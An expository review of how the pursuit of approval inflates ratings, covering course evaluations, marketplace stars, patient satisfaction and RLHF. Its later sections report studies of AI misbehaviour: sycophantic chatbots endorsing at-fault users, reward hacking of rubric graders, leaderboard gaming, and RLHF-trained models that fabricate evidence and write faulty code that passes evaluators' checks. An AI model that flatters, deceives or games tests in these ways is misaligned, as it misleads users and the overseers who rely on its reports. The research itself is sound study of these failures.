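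They did see the exam in advance, however, so they could choose how closely to prepare students for it. Carrell and West suggest that inexperienced professors may stick to what the exam covers while experienced ones teach more broadly. Students whose professors had more than three years of teaching experience did get worse results in the current course and better results in later ones. But Carrell and West call their explanations speculative, and they mention a more cynical one, that students with a disappointing calculus grade may work harder afterwards to make up for it. The later results would then credit some professors for their students' extra effort.

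Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found the same negative relation between ratings and later results at Bocconi University in Milan, a more ordinary institution than a military academy. They followed students who enrolled in 1998, whom the university had randomly assigned to classes with the same syllabus and exam. At Bocconi, teachers mostly marked their own students' papers, but a coordinator checked for large discrepancies, and students gave their ratings before the exam.

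In a 2011 working version, Braga and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Teachers can either explain the material properly, which takes effort from students, or drill them on exam questions, which takes less effort and raises grades in the current course but doesn't help in later ones. If students rate a course by the grade they expect minus the effort it takes, they will prefer the drilling. Teachers can then earn good ratings by making the term easier, even if they don't mark generously. The model also predicts that ratings will be less misleading in classes with many strong students, because the work is easier for them, and the data matched this prediction.

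### Ninety-seven studies and a disagreement

For decades, defenders of evaluations have relied on studies of courses taught in several sections, each with its own instructor but all with the same exam. If students learn more from the instructors they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores. In a much-cited 1981 review, Peter Cohen found a correlation of 0.43.

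*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) collected 97 such studies and argued that the earlier figure came largely from small samples. Many of the studies compared fewer than ten sections. A correlation must be at least about 0.88 to be statistically significant with five sections, compared with 0.28 with fifty. If journals prefer to publish significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report very high correlations, whatever the true correlation is.

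The average over all 97 studies, weighted by size, was 0.23, and it fell to 0.12 after correcting for this effect. In the 34 studies that also controlled for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected average was −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.07).

| | Ratings and results in the same course | Ratings and results in later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Carrell and West | Positive | Negative |
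| Braga and colleagues | Positive | Negative |
| Uttl and colleagues | Close to zero | Not measured |

All three studies are evidence against promoting lecturers based on their ratings, but their findings differ. Uttl and colleagues found almost no relation on the one measure where the other two studies found a positive one. This may be partly because a single section's exam results contain very little information about its teacher.

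Carrell and West's estimates give a rough idea of how little. In their data, professors account for a variance of 0.0028 in calculus results. Other differences between sections add 0.0255. Differences between individual students add 0.70, or 0.035 after averaging over a section of 20. Even a rating that measured the professor's contribution perfectly would then have a correlation with the section's average result of only

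$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0028}{0.0028+0.0255+0.035}} \approx 0.21$$

By that standard a correlation of 0.12 is respectable. The estimate of the professors' share is imprecise, and professors elsewhere may differ more, which would raise the ceiling. The evidence for the ratings is still weak, since the corrected correlation in studies that controlled for ability is at most 0.07. But the ceiling means that a weak correlation counts less against the ratings than it seems to, and that exam results from one section would be a poor replacement for them.

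Defenders also reply that students are the only people who sit through the whole course, so they see things about the teaching that no administrator can. Students can report whether the lecturer turned up, explained things clearly and answered questions, and hardly anyone objects to lecturers using such comments to improve. Grades and ratings would also be positively correlated if students learned more from good lecturers and rated them accordingly. Braga and colleagues acknowledge that a private university might decide to maximize satisfaction for its own sake, though they doubt that many people think this is what higher education is for.

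None of this really answers the results on later courses. A few follow-on grades at two selective institutions are a narrow measure of good teaching, but they reflect lasting knowledge better than an exam that students sit a few weeks after filling in the evaluation form.

### What lenient grading does to students

The evidence for the second claim, that leniency harms learning, is better. The US Naval Academy also assigns students to instructors at random. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) compared the grades instructors gave there with scores on common exams, and found that students of the more generous graders did worse in follow-on courses. But instructors who raised scores on the common exam also raised later results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that exam preparation was the problem at the Air Force Academy. Insler and colleagues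 think that generous grades mislead students about how hard a subject is and how much work it takes.

Denning and colleagues studied high schools, using data on 868,217 students in Los Angeles from 2004 to 2013 and on students throughout Maryland from 2013 to 2023. They predicted each student's grade from that year's standardized test score, earlier scores and grades, attendance and some other characteristics, and counted teachers as lenient if their students regularly got higher grades than predicted. To avoid mistaking an unusually good class for a lenient teacher, they estimated each teacher's leniency in a given year using data from the teacher's other years.

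The study measured two kinds of leniency: raising grades in general and being reluctant to fail anyone. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each, holding the other and the teacher's measured effectiveness constant.

| | Raising average grades | Passing more students |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's mathematics score, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations | No effect found |
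| Next year's English score, Los Angeles | −0.021 standard deviations | No effect found |
| Graduating from high school within five years, Los Angeles | −0.8 percentage points | +0.5 percentage points |
| Graduating from high school within five years, Maryland | −0.1 percentage points | +0.2 percentage points |
| Enrolling in college the following year, Maryland | −0.6 percentage points | No effect found |

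Raising average grades seems to reduce the incentive to study. The loss in later test scores was similar for weaker and stronger students. In mathematics, the loss was about a fifth of the gain from having a teacher who is one standard deviation better at raising test scores. In Maryland, the effect on later scores was much smaller.

Leniency at the pass mark works differently, because a student who fails has to repeat the course and may never graduate. In Los Angeles, where about a third of mathematics grades were failing, this leniency cut the chance of having to repeat a year by 1.2 percentage points, and most of the benefit went to weaker students. But it also had a drawback in Maryland, where it moved some students from four-year to two-year colleges.

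Maryland's records also include earnings. Denning and colleagues calculate that a teacher who is one standard deviation more generous with average grades lowers students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 per year of teaching, or about $2,300 per student. They multiplied an earnings loss of roughly 0.9% by average lifetime earnings of $522,000 in present value and by 92 students, then halved the result because the measure averages over a student's mathematics and English teachers. They observed a loss of $56 to $145 a year in the first six years after school, so the total depends on the same percentage loss continuing for a whole career.

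Students were not randomly assigned to these teachers, so the findings depend on how well the statistical controls capture differences between classes. Denning and colleagues tested this with information they had left out of the leniency measure, such as results from two years earlier, and found almost no sign of bias. Students of "lenient" teachers also do worse afterwards, whereas they should do better if those teachers were teaching something valuable that tests miss, such as working in groups.

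Denning and colleagues cite research by Landaud and others (2024) in which students who received higher grades by chance benefited in the long run. This is compatible with the findings on lenient grading, because a lucky grade gives one student an advantage with colleges and employers, while a lenient teacher gives a whole class less reason to work.

Denning and colleagues did not study why teachers were lenient, so their results don't show that seeking approval does this damage. Some teachers may have wanted to please students or parents, but others may have followed a school policy against failing people or believed that low grades discourage learning. Bowden and colleagues (2023) found that a statewide policy change in North Carolina that raised grades by rule lowered attendance and some students' college-entrance test scores. Leniency can evidently do harm even when teachers aren't trying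 to please anyone. Blaming course evaluations for this harm still requires evidence that the pressure for ratings made grading more lenient.

### Customers who choose their inspector

Vehicle inspection provides more direct evidence that the need to please makes a judge lenient. Car owners in New York State must have their vehicles' emissions tested but can choose the garage. Price competition is limited, so one of the few ways a garage can attract customers is by offering a good chance of passing. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed.

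Among these garages, leniency varies with the pressure to please drivers, a pattern mostly missing from the evidence on universities. The finding still comes from comparing existing garages, so it depends on adjusting properly for differences in the cars they test. Drivers show their approval by coming back next time rather than by filling in a rating form.

The driver also has very little reason to want an honest test, because other people breathe most of the exhaust. Students want a good grade, but most of them also want to learn something. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a short story is any good may or may not want an honest answer, depending on whether they want to improve the story or feel better about it.

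### What a model has to offer

RLHF can make a model lenient if raters even slightly prefer generous feedback to frank feedback, although the model gains nothing from a bargain with them.

Suppose raters prefer generous feedback 55% of the time. The usual reward model would then score it about 0.2 points higher than the alternative. If the model being trained initially gives generous feedback in 20% of its answers, the idealized version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analysed would raise that share to about 65% at an optimization pressure *β* of 10.

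As with agreement, raters may prefer praise more strongly when they are also the users. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on feedback about their own essay is in much the same position as a student who evaluates a course after getting a good mark on the midterm.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested several AI assistants for this sort of favouritism. They asked for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems, and varied only what the user said about the text. The assistants gave more positive feedback when users said they liked the text or had written it, and less positive feedback when users said they disliked it.

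This method detects favouritism towards the user, but it would miss a model that overpraises everyone equally. To detect general overpraise, researchers need an outside standard, such as human judgements of the same work. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) compared reviews of papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, using a detection program to identify those probably written with AI help. When an AI-assisted review and an ordinary one gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted review's score was higher 53.4% of the time.

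That is a small tilt, and reviewers who lean on AI may already be more generous or more hurried. The reviewers were using the AI to assess other people's papers, so flattery of the user cannot explain the tilt. Some of the generosity in AI feedback may be a general habit, much as some teachers grade easily whether or not their students rate them.

Praise from a chatbot is also less useful than a good grade, because an undeserved A still helps with a job application and a chatbot's praise for a cover letter won't impress an employer. The feedback helps the writer mainly by showing what to fix, and inflating it makes it much less useful for that. Insler and colleagues propose that lenient grading might harm students by leading them to misjudge how much work they still have to do, and this is therefore the harm that carries over best to chatbots. The loss of incentive that Denning and colleagues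 describe carries over less well, because a writer who wants to please an editor or win a prize has a reason to keep revising whatever the chatbot says about the draft. But the writer still has to know that the draft needs revising, and a student with an inflated grade will at least have another teacher next year.

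## Scores that rise while quality does not

Lenient grading can reduce how much students learn, but ratings can also become less useful even when the quality of the work stays the same. In rating inflation, the same work gets a higher score than it used to. Scores also rise when work improves, so measuring inflation requires separating the two causes.

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied ratings on a large online marketplace where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and data entry. After each job, the employer publicly rates the worker from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect five rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in all four other marketplaces they could get data for, including one for home rentals.

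### How ratings creep upwards

Filippas and colleagues describe a process that feeds on itself.

1. A low rating costs the worker future jobs or pay.
2. Employers know this. Many dislike doing harm, or fear an angry worker, so some give a good rating after a disappointing job.
3. The average rises, and a rating that used to be ordinary starts to look poor. On this marketplace, four stars was 0.26 above the average in early 2007 and 0.85 below it in May 2016.
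4. Giving four stars now does more harm than it used to, so employers become reluctant to give even that.

Their formal model shows that the last step isn't automatic. Suppose that half the workers are good and do 80% of their jobs well, while the other half are weak and do 20% well. Employers rate each job either good or bad. If all employers are honest, a worker with a good rating has an 80% chance of being a good worker, and one with a bad rating has a 20% chance. If nearly all employers give good ratings regardless of the work, the 80% falls to about 50%, the share of good workers overall. The few bad ratings still come from honest employers, so the 20% stays the same. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 30, so a bad rating does less damage and inflation slows down.

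But employers may be kind about mediocre work and still punish terrible work. Suppose half of weak workers' failures are terrible, while good workers' failures are only ever mediocre. If employers give bad ratings only for terrible work, only weak workers get them. A worker with a good rating then has a 62.5% chance of being good, compared with 0% for a worker with a bad rating. That gap is slightly larger than when everyone was honest, so an employer rating a mediocre job has as much reason as ever to be kind.

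### Public stars and private opinions

For a time, the marketplace also asked employers in confidence whether they would hire the worker again. About 15% answered "definitely not" or "probably not", while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly any employers gave a worker good feedback in private and a poor rating in public.

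In June 2014 the marketplace replaced the private question with a score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the private scores fell, apparently because employers were becoming less satisfied, while the same employers' public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

For the longer period, Filippas and colleagues trained a program to predict star ratings from employers' early written comments, then applied it to later ones. Based on the comments, the average rating should have risen from 3.96 to 4.25 by early 2016. It actually rose to 4.86, so about two-thirds of the increase was inflation. Training the program on comments from a later period gave an estimate of 57%. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Employers may also have begun to write more favorable comments about work of the same quality, in which case these estimates are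 too low.

The best evidence on the cause comes from March 2015, when the marketplace announced that it would publish averages of the private scores. It updated a worker's average only after every five new scores, so that workers couldn't tell which employer had given which score. The private scores began rising immediately, though at first by only about a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale, while the comments hardly changed. Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation, because employers stayed anonymous. Reluctance to harm the worker fits better, though Filippas and colleagues note that workers may also have started telling employers how much the private score now mattered.

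### Appraisals that decide pay

Managers are in a similar position when they appraise their staff. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies with 57,775 participants in total. Each study compared appraisals used for decisions such as pay and promotion with appraisals used only for research or staff development. The appraisals used for decisions were about a third of a standard deviation higher.

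The difference was 0.41 standard deviations in real workplaces and only 0.09 in laboratories, where nobody's pay was really at stake. It was also larger when managers rated their subordinates (0.40) than when subordinates rated their managers (0.09). This fits the idea that raters are more lenient when a bad rating would hurt the person being rated. But the results varied widely between studies, and some of these comparisons rest on only a few of them. The results show a gap between two kinds of appraisal rather than a rise over time, so they support the first two steps of the spiral but provide little evidence about the rest.

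A manager may inflate ratings even while trying to be accurate. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, consider a manager who feels six times worse about rating someone too low than about rating them too high by the same amount. Staff competence averages 50, with a standard deviation of 8, and the manager sees each person's performance with a random error of 6. Someone whose performance looks like a 60 has probably been a little lucky, so the best estimate is 56.4. The manager raises the rating to 61.5, where the chance that it is too low is one in seven. Someone who looks like a 40 gets 48.7.

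With perfect information, this manager would not inflate ratings at all. Golman and Bhatia therefore predict less leniency where the criteria are clear. But a rater who simply dislikes doing harm may be lenient even when the facts are obvious.

### What happens at the top of the scale

If everyone's rating rises by the same amount and the scale has no maximum, a reader who knows about the rise can subtract it. This doesn't always work on a five-star scale, because high ratings may reach the maximum before rising by the full amount. The table shows five workers whose quality never changes and whose honest ratings would be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Employers add the same bonus to each rating, up to a maximum of five.

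| Bonus | Ratings, best worker to worst | Average rating | Average quality of a worker with five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| +1 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| +2 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| +4 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

With a bonus of four, all five workers have five stars, so an employer who insists on five stars does no better than one who picks a worker at random. Subtracting the bonus doesn't help, because every worker then has one star. This is partly why some universities cap the share of top grades.

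Something like this happened on the marketplace. Filippas and colleagues estimated that noise, rather than differences between workers, accounted for 32% of the variation in ratings in 2007 and 70% in 2016. The estimate assumes that the spread of workers' true quality did not change.

Inflated ratings can still be useful when there are enough of them. Using a model fitted to eBay data and a survey, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) calculated in *Learning from Online Ratings* that buyers could correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions, even though the ratings were biased. The lost information matters most for new sellers with only a few ratings.

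### Why comparisons do not inflate

RLHF raters usually choose between two answers to the same prompt, so they can't be generous to both. The usual reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant *c* to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. The constant also has no effect when developers train a language model on these scores. In the idealized version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analysed, where answer *i* starts with probability $p_i$, the constant multiplies every answer's weight by the same extra factor, which cancels:

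$$\frac{p_i\,e^{\beta(r_i+c)}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\beta(r_j+c)}}=\frac{p_i\,e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\beta r_j}}$$

The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next. These scores have no maximum, so good answers don't pile up at the top. People also have little motive to inflate them, since nobody loses a job when an answer is rejected. This form of training therefore has no direct counterpart to the kind of inflation seen on the marketplace.

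The argument applies only to a bonus that every answer receives. A preference for answers that agree with the user still changes the differences between scores, so the model learns that preference in training.

### AI graders and fixed scales

Developers also train models on scores from AI graders, which often use a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. Rubric scores are absolute and have a maximum, so they can bunch at the top, as star ratings do.

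In a common training method, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer is rewarded according to how far its score is above the group's average. A grader that adds the same amount to every score does no harm unless the scores reach the maximum. If every answer gets full marks, every answer is exactly average and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports a training run in which every answer scored at least 0.8 in about 75% of groups. Unlike in the marketplace, scores were high because the model had improved until it met most of a fixed set of criteria, but whatever the cause, it is harder to tell which answers are better when scores are close to the maximum.

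A developer can't detect this problem from comparisons between answers alone and has to look at the absolute scores. *Focal Reward* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every score on a criterion changes how close the scores are to the maximum but not the differences between answers. *RuACT* (2026) proposes splitting a criterion that every answer passes into up to three finer ones that some answers pass and others fail.

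Rubric scores can also rise without a matching gain in quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 rubric items by what the grader had to check. Items that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that reward leaving something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The answers also got longer and made more incorrect claims. These are correlations, but they are what one would expect if a model learned to include everything that might earn a point.

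An AI grader's standards can shift as well. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 grader designs and found that longer, more detailed instructions nearly always made graders stricter. Two designs that differed only in the underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items. If a developer changes the grader between two versions of a product and the new grader is more lenient, the developer could easily mistake the higher scores for an improvement in the product.

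AI judges may also become more lenient when their scores have consequences, as managers do when pay is at stake. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told three AI judges that their scores would affect whether the rated model was retrained, shut down or released to millions of people. On average, this made the judges slightly less likely to call the same answers unsafe, though the effect was uneven. This result doesn't show that the judges were lenient on purpose. The leniency also couldn't spiral in this experiment, because no judge saw the others' scores.

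### Courting the voters

Scoring by comparison stops everyone's score from rising together, but a competitor can still get ahead by pleasing the judge. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to calculate each model's score from the votes, and publishes the ranking. Companies advertise high rankings, so they have good reason to please the voters.

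Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was possible.

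Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good, because each score contains some luck. When the team submitted two identical copies of one model as an experiment, one scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

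New votes after the release gradually remove this luck, but not the advantage of having chosen the version that voters find most charming. Two different versions of a larger model submitted by the team scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though luck probably explains part of that gap too.

Companies can also train on the questions and votes they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test resembling the site's questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this interest. Still, the experiments show directly how a score can rise without a general improvement.

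Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 was a more public example. An experimental version of its Maverick model, tuned to appeal to human voters, reached second place on the site. Meta had released a different version, which later came 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

The operators disputed *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They argued that a company that chooses to submit more tests isn't treating anyone else unfairly, and that it makes no sense to publish scores for models the public can't use. Neither point removes the advantage of picking the best of many attempts.

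They had already developed a partial correction for charm, called "style control". It adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation, so that a model gets less credit for votes it probably won with longer answers or more bullet points. They made the adjusted ranking the default in 2025. Style control can correct only for features that somebody has thought to measure, and a confident mistake may look just like a confident correct answer.

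## Satisfied now, worse off later: patient and customer satisfaction

Evaluators often discover a confident mistake eventually, but they may already have given their rating. A shopper may rate a sales assistant before the television arrives. A hospital patient may fill in a survey soon after going home, long before anyone knows how well the treatment worked. Some people never find out, because they can't see what would have happened otherwise.

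Coughs and colds show how an unneeded treatment can please a patient. Viruses cause the vast majority of acute respiratory infections, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. But a patient who asks for an antibiotic and gets one will usually recover anyway, and may well credit the drug. Needless prescriptions also encourage antibiotic resistance, which mainly harms other people. A doctor who refuses to prescribe an unneeded antibiotic gives better care but may get a worse rating.

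### How satisfaction came to affect pay

American hospitals survey a sample of their discharged patients with a standard questionnaire called HCAHPS, which asks, for example, how often nurses listened carefully. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 tied the results to payments from Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. Medicare withholds a small percentage of hospitals' payments and returns it according to a performance score. In the 2014 financial year it withheld 1.25%, and the survey made up 30% of the score, according to slides by the health researcher Ron Hays of UCLA. Roughly 0.4% of the payments therefore depended on the survey.

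That is not much for a hospital, but an individual doctor may have more at stake. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) notes that health plans also use satisfaction surveys to set doctors' incentive pay. It cites earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order discretionary services, such as advanced scans for acute low back pain.

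### Do satisfied patients fare worse?

Fenton and colleagues used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had recently seen a doctor. Patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers divided the patients into four groups by satisfaction and compared the groups' use of health care in the following year. They also checked death records for 36,428 of the patients over an average of 3.9 years. They adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health and earlier use of health care, among other things.

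The most satisfied patients cost 8.8% more to treat than the least satisfied and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. They were also more likely to die. The table shows each group's death rate as a multiple of the rate among the least satisfied (the hazard ratio).

| Satisfaction | All patients | Without the sickest patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 1.08 | 1.17 |
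| Third quarter | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Highest quarter | 1.26 | 1.44 |

Only the figures for the highest quarter are statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.26 runs from 1.05 to 1.53.

Critics object that seriously ill patients may depend more on their doctors and feel more grateful to them, and are also more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their most satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health on average, and the association between satisfaction and death grew stronger when they left out people in poor health and people with three or more chronic diseases. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, which used later data from the same national survey, also found that healthier patients and those who cost more to treat were more satisfied.

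These checks don't remove the problem. The eight chronic diseases on Fenton and colleagues' list don't include cancer. Self-rated health and earlier spending would capture some of what is missing, but they can't show who is close to death. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, patients who called their health "poor" were more likely to be in the most satisfied group than those who called it "excellent". Temperament may also matter. In *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction*, Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer (2020) surveyed 13,902 hospital patients and found that those who preferred to leave decisions to their doctor were more satisfied.

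The size of the effect is another reason to doubt the finding on deaths, though the finding on spending is easier to believe. In a commentary quoted in the online discussion *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, the physician Brenda Sirovich noted that the excess in deaths was far larger than the excess in hospital admissions. About 3.8% of the patients died during the study, so a 26% excess is roughly 0.9 deaths per 100 people. The most satisfied group had about one extra person admitted per 100 each year, or four over the whole period if the gap persisted. If unnecessary admissions caused the extra deaths, nearly one in four of those admissions must have been fatal. Drugs and outpatient treatment could account for some of the deaths, but a more plausible explanation is that the most satisfied group included more people who were already dying.

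Comparisons between hospitals, however, mostly link higher satisfaction with better care. Glickman and colleagues (2010) studied heart attack patients at 25 American hospitals and found that hospitals with more satisfied patients followed treatment guidelines more closely. Fewer of their heart attack patients died, even after adjusting for guideline adherence. Doyle and colleagues (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that better patient experience usually went with safer and more effective care. According to *Elements of patient satisfaction*, research has also linked satisfaction with inpatient care and discharge planning to a lower risk of readmission within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports that Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient on major operations at highly rated hospitals.

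Both sets of findings could be right. A hospital with enough good nurses will please its patients and also notice complications sooner, so approval and quality rise together. Two patients of the same doctor may differ in satisfaction because one is easier to please or got the prescription they wanted. Neither kind of comparison shows what happens when a doctor or hospital starts trying harder for good ratings.

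Defenders of the surveys also distinguish experience from satisfaction. *Let Us Take It into Our Own Hands* describes patient experience as what happened from the patient's point of view, while satisfaction probably reflects the patient's expectations. Hays argues that patients are the best source of information on things like communication and courtesy, and that their reports complement technical measures of quality. This is a good reason to ask patients how often the doctor listened, but it doesn't justify dismissing Fenton and colleagues' results, because four of their five questions were of this kind.

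### Refusing a request

Studies of particular requests come closer to the trade-off doctors face. Martinez and colleagues (2018) examined 8,437 telemedicine consultations for respiratory infections. Patients gave the doctor five stars 91% of the time if they got an antibiotic, 86% if they got some other drug and 73% if they got no prescription. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (2024) found a similar pattern at a company that was trying to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. Five-star ratings were more likely after either kind of prescription and after longer visits.

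In Martinez and colleagues' figures, patients who got an antibiotic were more satisfied than those who got no prescription, but getting a different drug closed nearly three-quarters of that gap. Many patients may mainly want to leave the visit with some kind of treatment. If so, a doctor could keep most of the approval by recommending something harmless for the symptoms.

Some patients don't want an antibiotic. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* followed patients with coughs in several countries, 95% of whom were satisfied with their visit. Satisfaction did not generally depend on getting an antibiotic, but patients who had hoped for one were less satisfied if they left without it. In a 2026 Turkish study, *Patient Expectations, Satisfaction and Perceptions of Specialization in Family Medicine*, people who said they would not be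 pleased if a doctor granted their request for antibiotics had higher health literacy, and patients who know what antibiotics can't do have less reason to be dissatisfied when a doctor refuses them.

Jerant and colleagues (2018), a team that included Fenton, looked at other kinds of requests in 1,319 visits to family doctors. Patients whose doctor refused a referral ranked about 20 percentile points lower in satisfaction than those whose doctor agreed to one. The gap was similar for most new drugs, and about half as large for painkillers and laboratory tests. The researchers could not determine whether each refusal was medically right, so they measured how refusing affects patient satisfaction but not whether agreeing harms patients.

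Some doctors avoid displeasing patients by disguising the refusal. In *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs*, an interview study in China, one doctor admitted telling patients that a drug was out of stock and sending them to a pharmacy. The patient leaves less annoyed, but learns nothing about why the drug is a bad idea and may buy it anyway.

Doctors can do better by taking more time with patients. The review *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care* found lower satisfaction at practices that prescribed few antibiotics, but high satisfaction among patients who received information and reassurance. Fenton and colleagues also note that doctors can refuse a request without losing the patient's approval if they address the worry behind it, though this requires longer visits. Short appointments may therefore cause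 some of the conflict between approval and good care.

### The questions about pain

The HCAHPS survey used to include questions about how often staff had controlled the patient's pain well and done everything they could to help with it. As deaths from opioids rose, doctors and politicians worried that hospitals were prescribing more opioids to get better scores. Starting with the 2018 financial year, Medicare stopped counting the answers towards hospitals' payments. It replaced the questions with ones about how staff had talked about pain, then dropped those too in 2019.

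Medicare officials acted as a precaution and knew of no study linking the survey scores to opioid prescribing. Lee and colleagues (2017) compared hospitals in Michigan and found no correlation between the amount of opioids prescribed to surgical patients and the hospitals' pain scores. But Sites and colleagues (2018) studied individual patients with conditions such as arthritis and back pain, and found that heavier opioid users were more satisfied with their care. Hospitals apparently could not raise their scores much by prescribing more. Doctors who believed that prescribing more would raise scores may still have done so, and a correlation between prescriptions and scores would not reveal this.

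### Advice that people like

People now take many personal problems to chatbots, and can rate the advice long before they see its effects. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models approve of what users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by posters the community had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

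Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, described in a 2025 preprint. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

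On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in situations in which online voters had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. Telling participants that a person had written the reply made them trust it more, but did not change how much it swayed them.

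The experiments with imagined conflicts are better evidence that people prefer bad advice, because they had an outside verdict to compare the advice with. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault. The critical chatbot condemned the user's behaviour whatever had happened, so some participants may have been right to dislike its advice. Without a neutral chatbot, it is also hard to tell how much of the difference came from one chatbot's praise rather than the other's criticism. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check whether anyone's relationships suffered. They infer that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but did not train any models to test this.

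### Raters in a hurry

Evaluators can also approve a bad answer because they have too little time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this problem worse. In their reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements, so they had no reason to approve an answer merely because they liked it.

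Wen and colleagues trained two small models with RLHF and compared the models' answers before and after. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Their evaluators had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

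| | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Reading, judgements of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was unearned. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's attempt, yet evaluators found the untrained model's program easier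 to reject.

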